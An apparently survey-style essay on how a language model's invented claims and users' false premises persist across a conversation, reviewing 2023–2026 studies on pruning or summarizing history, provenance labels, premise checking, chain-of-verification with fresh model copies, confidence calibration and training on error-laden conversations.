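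Removing the model's earlier answers can also remove the record of what the user agreed to. If the model offers to leave employees' names out of a report and the user replies "Yes, do that", a history of the user's turns alone doesn't show what "that" was. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* that users in WildChat accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24%. Deleting the proposals makes it impossible to tell which ones users implicitly accepted and which they did not take up.

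Summaries avoid some of these losses, but the model has to write them without knowing what the user will ask next. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so the model can't tell from the summary which one occurred. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose exact figures and exceptions to rules first. A program can reduce the damage by storing the full conversation elsewhere and retrieving an old answer when a user refers to it, but this also puts any errors in that answer back into the model's context.

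Preserving every fact may not be enough. In one case in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), twelve shortened histories all recorded that a candidate article had eight authors when the question required seven, but they differed in whether they treated the mismatch as decisive. That difference separated searches that succeeded quickly from those that used up all their allowed steps.

### Labels for individual statements

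Instead of deleting an answer, a program could mark what each statement in it is based on. The audit conversation might produce these labels:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Late deliveries rose by a tenth. | Stated in the review |
| The software changed before the supervisors left. | Inferred from dates in the review |
| The warehouse failed its audit. | Supplied by the user, not in the review |
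| Gaps in the stock records caused the failure. | Guessed by the model |

The program would have to copy the labels into every summary. Otherwise, the summary for the manager would again present the gaps as fact.

Similar schemes exist for other purposes. *TRACER* (2026) requires an agent to cite an exact passage from a tool's output for each sentence of its answer, and to state whether the sentence quotes the passage, condenses it or draws an inference from it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) rates memories saved by ChatGPT on a five-point scale from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". Neither scheme labels a model's earlier answers for the model to reread.

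A program can identify who sent each message, but deciding whether a statement is an inference or a guess requires judgement, and leaving this to a model is risky. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that when models were asked to identify the passages behind an answer, about half of the results failed verification. Requiring an exact quotation helps because a program can check that the words are in the review, although it can't easily check that they support the claim.

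Labels written in the conversation can also be forged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a text's claimed source, its position in the conversation format, and a source verified by something outside the text. Only the last is secure against someone who can edit the conversation. A program could provide this verification by signing each tool's output with a secret key. The signature would prove that a search tool returned a passage, but not that the passage was true.

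### Do labels work?

Several studies from 2026 tested parts of this idea. The first problem is that summarizing a text can remove its labels. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims as a note in two formats. One put the source and degree of certainty in separate labelled fields, and the other put them in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed each note together with several others into a total of 25 or 12 words.

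Labelled fields work better than hedges in brackets. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's uncertain status in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed note longer did not help. With the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of the bracketed claims into plain facts, compared with 11% of those with fields. Even with fields, Haiku lost most of the labels under such tight limits, often along with the claim itself.

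Models do not always act on a label. In the earlier experiments on access to a computer system, Kwon also added a note that the stored role was unverified. Wrong approvals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77% to 18%, but for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B they stayed at 77%. When the stored role was correct, the note led Claude Haiku 4.5 to refer 74% of requests to a human unnecessarily. Attributing the claim to a user made little difference in four of the five models. Labelling a statement only with its source may therefore have less effect than labelling how well supported it is, and neither works reliably on every model.

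Chen and colleagues tested labels for agreements. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version and ignores the offer in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. Given the complete history, four models handled both versions correctly in only 3% to 14% of pairs.

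The researchers then gave the models the text of each proposal, with or without a label saying whether the user had accepted it. The label raised the success rate from 9% to 34% for a Qwen model and from 7% to 41% for a DeepSeek model, but a Gemini model stayed near zero. In a separate test with reasoning switched on, the label raised DeepSeek's rate from 7% to 73%. The labels were accurate by design, so these figures don't measure how well a model would produce its own.

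They also built a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where in the conversation this happened. A program checks the ledger before any important action. With the full history, this raised the success rate from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. Part of the benefit came from the check itself, since in another test Qwen did not do significantly better with the ledger than with similar checks against the original conversation.

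A more elaborate record also shows which statements depend on which. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model classify each statement, for example as an observation, a hypothesis or a revision, and link it to the statements that support it. If the user in the audit conversation said there had been no audit, their program would follow the links from the failed audit to the supposed gaps in the records, and from there to the stock counts and new scanners. It would flag all of these, but not the rise in late deliveries.

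On questions about facts that later messages had replaced, this record raised five models' accuracy from 46–95% to 94–98%. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form for that test, but the method still did better than ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract them from raw text. The questions covered outdated facts, not facts a model had made up. If the model that builds the record labels a guess as an observation, the record will show everything that depends on the guess as well supported.

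The most direct test of the idea would be to label every statement in an ordinary conversation as coming from the user, a document, an inference or a guess, and then count how many invented claims carried over. None of these experiments did this. The test should include some false labels, because a citation can make an error look better supported. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that when researchers planted wrong values in an agent's memory, 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited the altered record.

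### When the user has repeated the invention

Suppose the user in the boardroom example now writes, "Say more about the budget dispute in the letter." The table compares what happens to the invented detail before and after this message.

| Option | Only the model has mentioned the dispute | The user has repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | It stays | It stays |
| Keep the user's turns | It goes | It stays |
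| Keep the last exchange | It goes unless the last answer contains it | It stays while the message is recent |
| Summarise each answer | It may stay, often without its hedge | It stays |
| Restart from the user's requests | It goes | It probably stays, perhaps as a plain fact |
| Label each statement | It stays, marked as a guess if the label is right | It stays, possibly marked as coming from the user |

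Removing the model's answers at this stage could make the problem worse, because it deletes the evidence that the dispute began as the model's guess. It also leaves in place the user's false premise that the finance director resigned.

A label could preserve a claim's origin only if it recorded more than the latest speaker. If the user repeated the model's guess, "supplied by the user" would be accurate but misleading. "Guessed by the model, then repeated by the user" would be more useful, but the program would have to compare each new statement with the model's earlier answers to apply it. The program would also have to allow for a user with separate knowledge of the dispute, who may have repeated the guess because she knows it is true. It can't determine this from the conversation, but the model could ask her how she knows.

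## Checking premises, asking a fresh copy and training models to recover

Deleting a model's earlier answers does not remove the user's own false premises, such as the failed audit. One remedy is to check what a question takes for granted before answering it. Two remedies for the model's own errors are to put the question to a fresh copy that has not read the earlier answer and to train the model on conversations that contain mistakes.

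### Checking what a question takes for granted

Programs usually check a question's presuppositions in three steps. A model first lists them. The same model or a separate fact-checking tool then judges each one, sometimes using retrieved documents. Finally, the model answers the question or corrects it. For "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", the list should include the claim that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother, and the check should reject it.

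Many tests of such methods consist largely of faulty questions, so a model that objects to everything does well on them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, used four sets that also contain sound questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 5, giving a 5 for fully correcting the false premise of a faulty question or for raising no objection to a sound one. The table shows the scores Gemini 3 Flash gave its own replies when it answered questions about cancer without documents. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

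| Method | Faulty questions fully corrected | Sound questions answered without objection | Average score if 13% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.6 |
| List the presuppositions and check each | 57% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Instructions tuned on faulty questions only | 97% | 21% | 2.9 |
| Ask if the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.7 |

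The 13% is a rough estimate from 100 WildChat questions that the researchers read and classified. Sampling error alone could put the true share between about 8% and 21%, and people asking about medicine or law may be wrong more often. Wang and colleagues found that answering directly was the best method overall when 13% of questions were faulty. On the cancer questions, the method in the last row would beat answering directly only if about 60% were faulty.

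The scoring treats a needless objection and a missed falsehood as equally bad, although a missed falsehood about cancer treatment could do far more harm. A score of 5 on a sound question means only that the answer didn't challenge the question, not that the answer was correct.

Most of the errors came from the fact-checking step. When the researchers gave Gemini the right presuppositions to check, it rejected 93% of the false ones about cancer but also 67% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from a database, with web search, it rejected 94% of the false ones and 24% of the true ones. The small open models rejected more than half of the true presuppositions in every setting. Letting Gemini reason first usually made it reject more true presuppositions.

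Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove. The instructions may have encouraged this by allowing only the answers "true" and "false", so a checker with no evidence either way couldn't answer "I don't know".

Even a much better checker would raise many false alarms, because most questions are sound. Suppose 5% of questions are faulty, and a checker flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it flags 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 95 of its 140 flags (68%) are wrong. Catching every faulty question would only reduce that share to 95 of 145 (66%). If 13% of questions were faulty and the checker's original rates stayed the same, 43% of its flags would be wrong.

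Questions with several presuppositions make this worse. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of true presuppositions and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 27% (1 − 0.9³) of questions with three true presuppositions.

A wrong flag does more harm if the program refuses to answer than if it only adds a short note. For a pasted document, the checker also needs a "not mentioned" verdict in addition to "stated" and "contradicted". The model could then reply that the review does not mention an audit and ask where the user heard about it. This reply would be useful whether or not the warehouse had failed an audit.

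Training may improve the check. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to look for false premises in questions about images, partly by rewarding sound reasoning as well as right answers. Of the questions the model flagged, 86.2% were faulty, up from 84.0%. Of those it passed as sound, 74.9% were sound, up from 70.9%. Both gains are modest. These figures imply that at least a quarter of the test questions were faulty. In ordinary use, where faulty questions are presumably rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

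### Asking a copy that has not read the answer

A model that checks its own answer usually has that answer in its context. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions without the draft in context, and then revise the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

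The main experiments used Llama 65B, an early model from Meta. In the simplest version, the model wrote and answered the check questions with the draft still in its context. In another, it answered each question in a separate prompt that did not contain the draft. A third version added a step in which the model compared each of these answers with the draft. The table shows the results for short biographies.

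| Method | Facts that were correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Check questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added about 3 percentage points, and the explicit comparison added nearly 8. An average biography still had about nine correct facts, while the number of false ones fell from about seven to three or four. For lists of people with a certain profession and birthplace, the best version removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the right ones.

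Only about 17% of the names Llama gave in these lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of separate questions about the same names correctly. Part of this difference arises because it is easier to say where a politician was born than to think of several politicians born in one city. Still, Llama could have rejected many of its own errors, as GPT-4 could with the factors of 9,677.

The wording of the check also matters. On a harder set of lists, open questions gave slightly better results than yes/no questions that contained the claim, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. Open questions can also be suggestive. The model reads its draft to write the check questions, so after inventing a budget dispute it might write, "What was the budget dispute about?" That question would pass the invention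 to a copy that has never seen the draft.

The benefit of a separate check is less clear for newer models. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them under four conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

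| Review | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly did better than a second review in the same session, although the language of the reviews also differed. It was not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Song first reported a significant difference there, but withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records might not be the model's own output. Every kind of review found fewer than 30% of the errors. A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), found that additional rounds of fresh review did not help.

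This experiment may understate the value of a new session for carried-over errors. Song added the errors after the model had written the texts, so the original conversations contained no reasoning supporting them. By contrast, a conversation that has relied on a budget dispute for three turns contains such reasoning. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides some evidence that position matters, since models judged the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than in a user's message.

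### What a fresh copy can't know

A program can put the same question in neutral words to any number of fresh copies of a model, each with no record of the others. An officer who has asked a witness a leading question can't start over this way, because the witness has already heard it.

The copies still share the same training, and so the same gaps and biases. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls one result of this a self-consistent error, in which a model's wrong answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Agreement among copies can even be a bad sign. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark scores.

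A copy with no document can therefore catch only errors that the model knows enough to recognise, so the boardroom question needs a copy that has the minutes. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit for chain-of-verification, and adds that retrying without outside feedback can keep old errors or introduce new ones.

Some newer systems check against documents this way. In *PAVE* (2026), a program tests whether retrieved text supports a draft's conclusion, rather than whether the model agrees with itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers each check question from documents, searches for more if its confidence is low, and marks for the user any claim it could not verify.

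Correcting a draft from evidence risks changing its intent. The survey describes an editing program that raised the share of supported content by 12.9 points on one set of questions but kept the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. A letter to shareholders could pass such a check but no longer be what the user wanted.

### A line-up for answers

A program can also ask the model how sure it is, but the question itself may raise the model's confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* gives the example of a model that does not know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. Both can't be right, so the two figures should total no more than 100%, and the excess is a sign that the model is accepting whatever it reads.

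The researchers use this excess to correct the figure. The model generates an answer and several alternatives, then rates each in a separate prompt. The program divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = stated confidence / max(1, total confidence)

If the model also gave 30% to 1985, the total would be 1.5, and its confidence in 1980 would fall from 60% to 40%. The maximum in the formula prevents the program from raising a low confidence when the model gives every option a low confidence. The full method averages the adjusted figure with the fraction of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer.

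Police line-ups use a similar idea. An officer who shows a witness only the suspect and asks "Is this him?" learns little from a yes. In a line-up, the suspect stands among fillers, people known to be innocent who fit the witness's description. A witness who is guessing will often pick a filler, and the police will know the choice is wrong.

Like the fillers in a police lineup, the alternatives have to be plausible and different from one another, so the program gives less weight to alternatives that overlap in meaning. Without this step, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions rose from 17 to 36 percentage points, worse than the 24 points with no adjustment.

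The comparison is imperfect because a witness sees several faces and may choose the closest match, while the model rates each answer without seeing the others, as if several identical witnesses were each shown one photograph. If the model saw the answers together, it could use arithmetic to make the percentages add up to 100, which would hide the inconsistency.

The method set the level of confidence well. On difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1's average gap fell from 55 points with the model's unadjusted confidence to 16 after the adjustment and 9 with the full method. Results were weaker when the program couldn't read the model's token probabilities. The full method still kept the gap to 16 points, but it scored a right answer above a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for asking repeatedly and counting matching answers.

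A line-up also fails if the culprit is absent and the witness assumes he is there. To explain the finance director's resignation, a model might generate a budget dispute, ill health and a better job as alternatives, but all three presuppose that the director resigned. Unless the alternatives include "the minutes do not mention a resignation", the method can only help the model choose among invented explanations.

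### Training on conversations that contain errors

The checks described so far don't change the model. Nam and colleagues, who measured the damage from uncorrected wrong answers, also tried training models to resist it. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding three small open models for correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Some training runs used only the questions, while others first put wrong answers into the conversation.

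When tested on conversations with wrong answers from the assistant, models trained with such errors scored 43% higher than models given the same training without them. When the wrong answers came from the user, they scored 60% higher. They also improved on some subjects that the training questions didn't cover.

These averages combine very different results. When the errors appeared under the assistant's name, Gemma 2 2B averaged 63% on social reasoning after training with errors and 25% after training without them. Qwen3-4B averaged about 58% on science and general knowledge either way. Some of the 60% also reflects damage done by the ordinary training, which made it a weak comparison in places. On one set of science questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, ordinary training cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 72% to 14%, while training with errors raised it to 92%.

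A model could earn the reward by working out the answer afresh, or by learning that an answer already in the conversation is wrong and choosing a different one. Gemma's results on graduate-level science questions look more like the second. After training with errors, it scored 34% when the conversation contained a wrong answer repeated three times, but only 14% on its first attempt with no wrong answer in the conversation. Avoiding the planted answer and guessing at random among the other three options would give a score of 33%.

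This may be a coincidence. A score of 14% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so Gemma may often have failed to give a usable answer. The Qwen models showed no such pattern. On the same questions, Qwen3-4B scored 45% on a first attempt and 18% after three repetitions of a wrong answer, which was barely better than before training. It had not learned to recover or to avoid the planted answer.

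Nam and colleagues claim only that the training preserves a model's existing ability in a bad context. When the models made their own mistakes over three attempts, those trained with errors did about as well as the others in most tests. The exception was again Gemma on the science questions, where it scored 35% with this training instead of 27%.

The main results include only conversations that contain a mistake. A better test would also include conversations in which the earlier answer was right, because recovering properly means keeping correct answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 earlier answers are correct and a model that starts again gets 80 right. Rejecting every earlier answer would lower its score from 90 to 80.

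*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a reward that depends less directly on errors. A program merges everything the user has said into one request. A reply in the conversation receives a higher reward if the model's original version would have been likely to give the same reply to the merged request. This gives the model a standard to move towards, as in the training by Zheng and colleagues. The method would not remove a false premise supplied by the user, because the merged request would contain it too.

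Developers can also train models to do this checking. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained small Gemma models to verify facts before answering, which reduced false answers without making the models answer fewer questions. It tested the models on separate questions, so the results do not show whether the models would keep verifying facts in a long conversation.

### The audit conversation again

The original audit conversation began with a loaded question and ended with a plan to fix gaps that nobody had observed in the stock records. Suppose the user now pastes in the same warehouse review, asks "What problems does this review describe?" and tells the model to say so if the review doesn't cover something. The model lists the change of software, the two departures and the late deliveries, and it doesn't try to explain an audit because the question doesn't mention one.

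The user has heard that the warehouse failed an audit, so she asks the model whether the review mentions one. The model's answer is no. The audit may still have taken place, and she can check with a colleague.

Suppose the model still mistakenly adds that the new software probably left gaps in the stock records. The user then asks for the passage behind each statement. The model quotes the sentence with the figure for the late deliveries, but the only sentence it can quote for the gaps is the one about the software, which contains no information about the accuracy of the records.

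The program then gives the review, without the conversation, to a fresh copy of the model and prompts it to report what the review contains about the stock records. The copy finds no mention of gaps. The prompt "How serious were the gaps in the stock records?" would have been a poor check because it would have passed the invented claim of gaps to the copy.

Finally, the model explicitly withdraws the claim, saying that the review gives no evidence of gaps in the stock records and that the earlier suggestion was a guess. The program keeps this statement in every later summary. When the user asks what to do before the next audit, the model recommends getting the last audit report and finding out why deliveries are late, and it does not recommend barcode scanners.

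| Step | Evidence from models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | Neutral questions often bring out knowledge that loaded ones do not, but the studies used direct questions, not open requests. | Partly tested |
| Permission to say the document is silent | Some tests offer "I do not know", but they do not isolate the effect of permission. | Mostly analogy with witnesses |
| Request for the source | A program can check an exact quotation, but not easily whether it supports the claim. | Partly tested |
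| Separate check | It improved answers in 2023. In Song's test, it beat a second review in the same session but not clearly a first one. | Tested, with mixed results |
| Explicit retraction | Supplying the right number restored Serval's count in all 20 runs. Warning models that a draft was wrong often left them worse off than having no draft. | Tested on narrow tasks |

None of these studies tested the five steps together, so the repaired conversation is only an illustration of how they might work. A program, rather than the user, would probably have to run the later steps. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with chatbots, users tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions.
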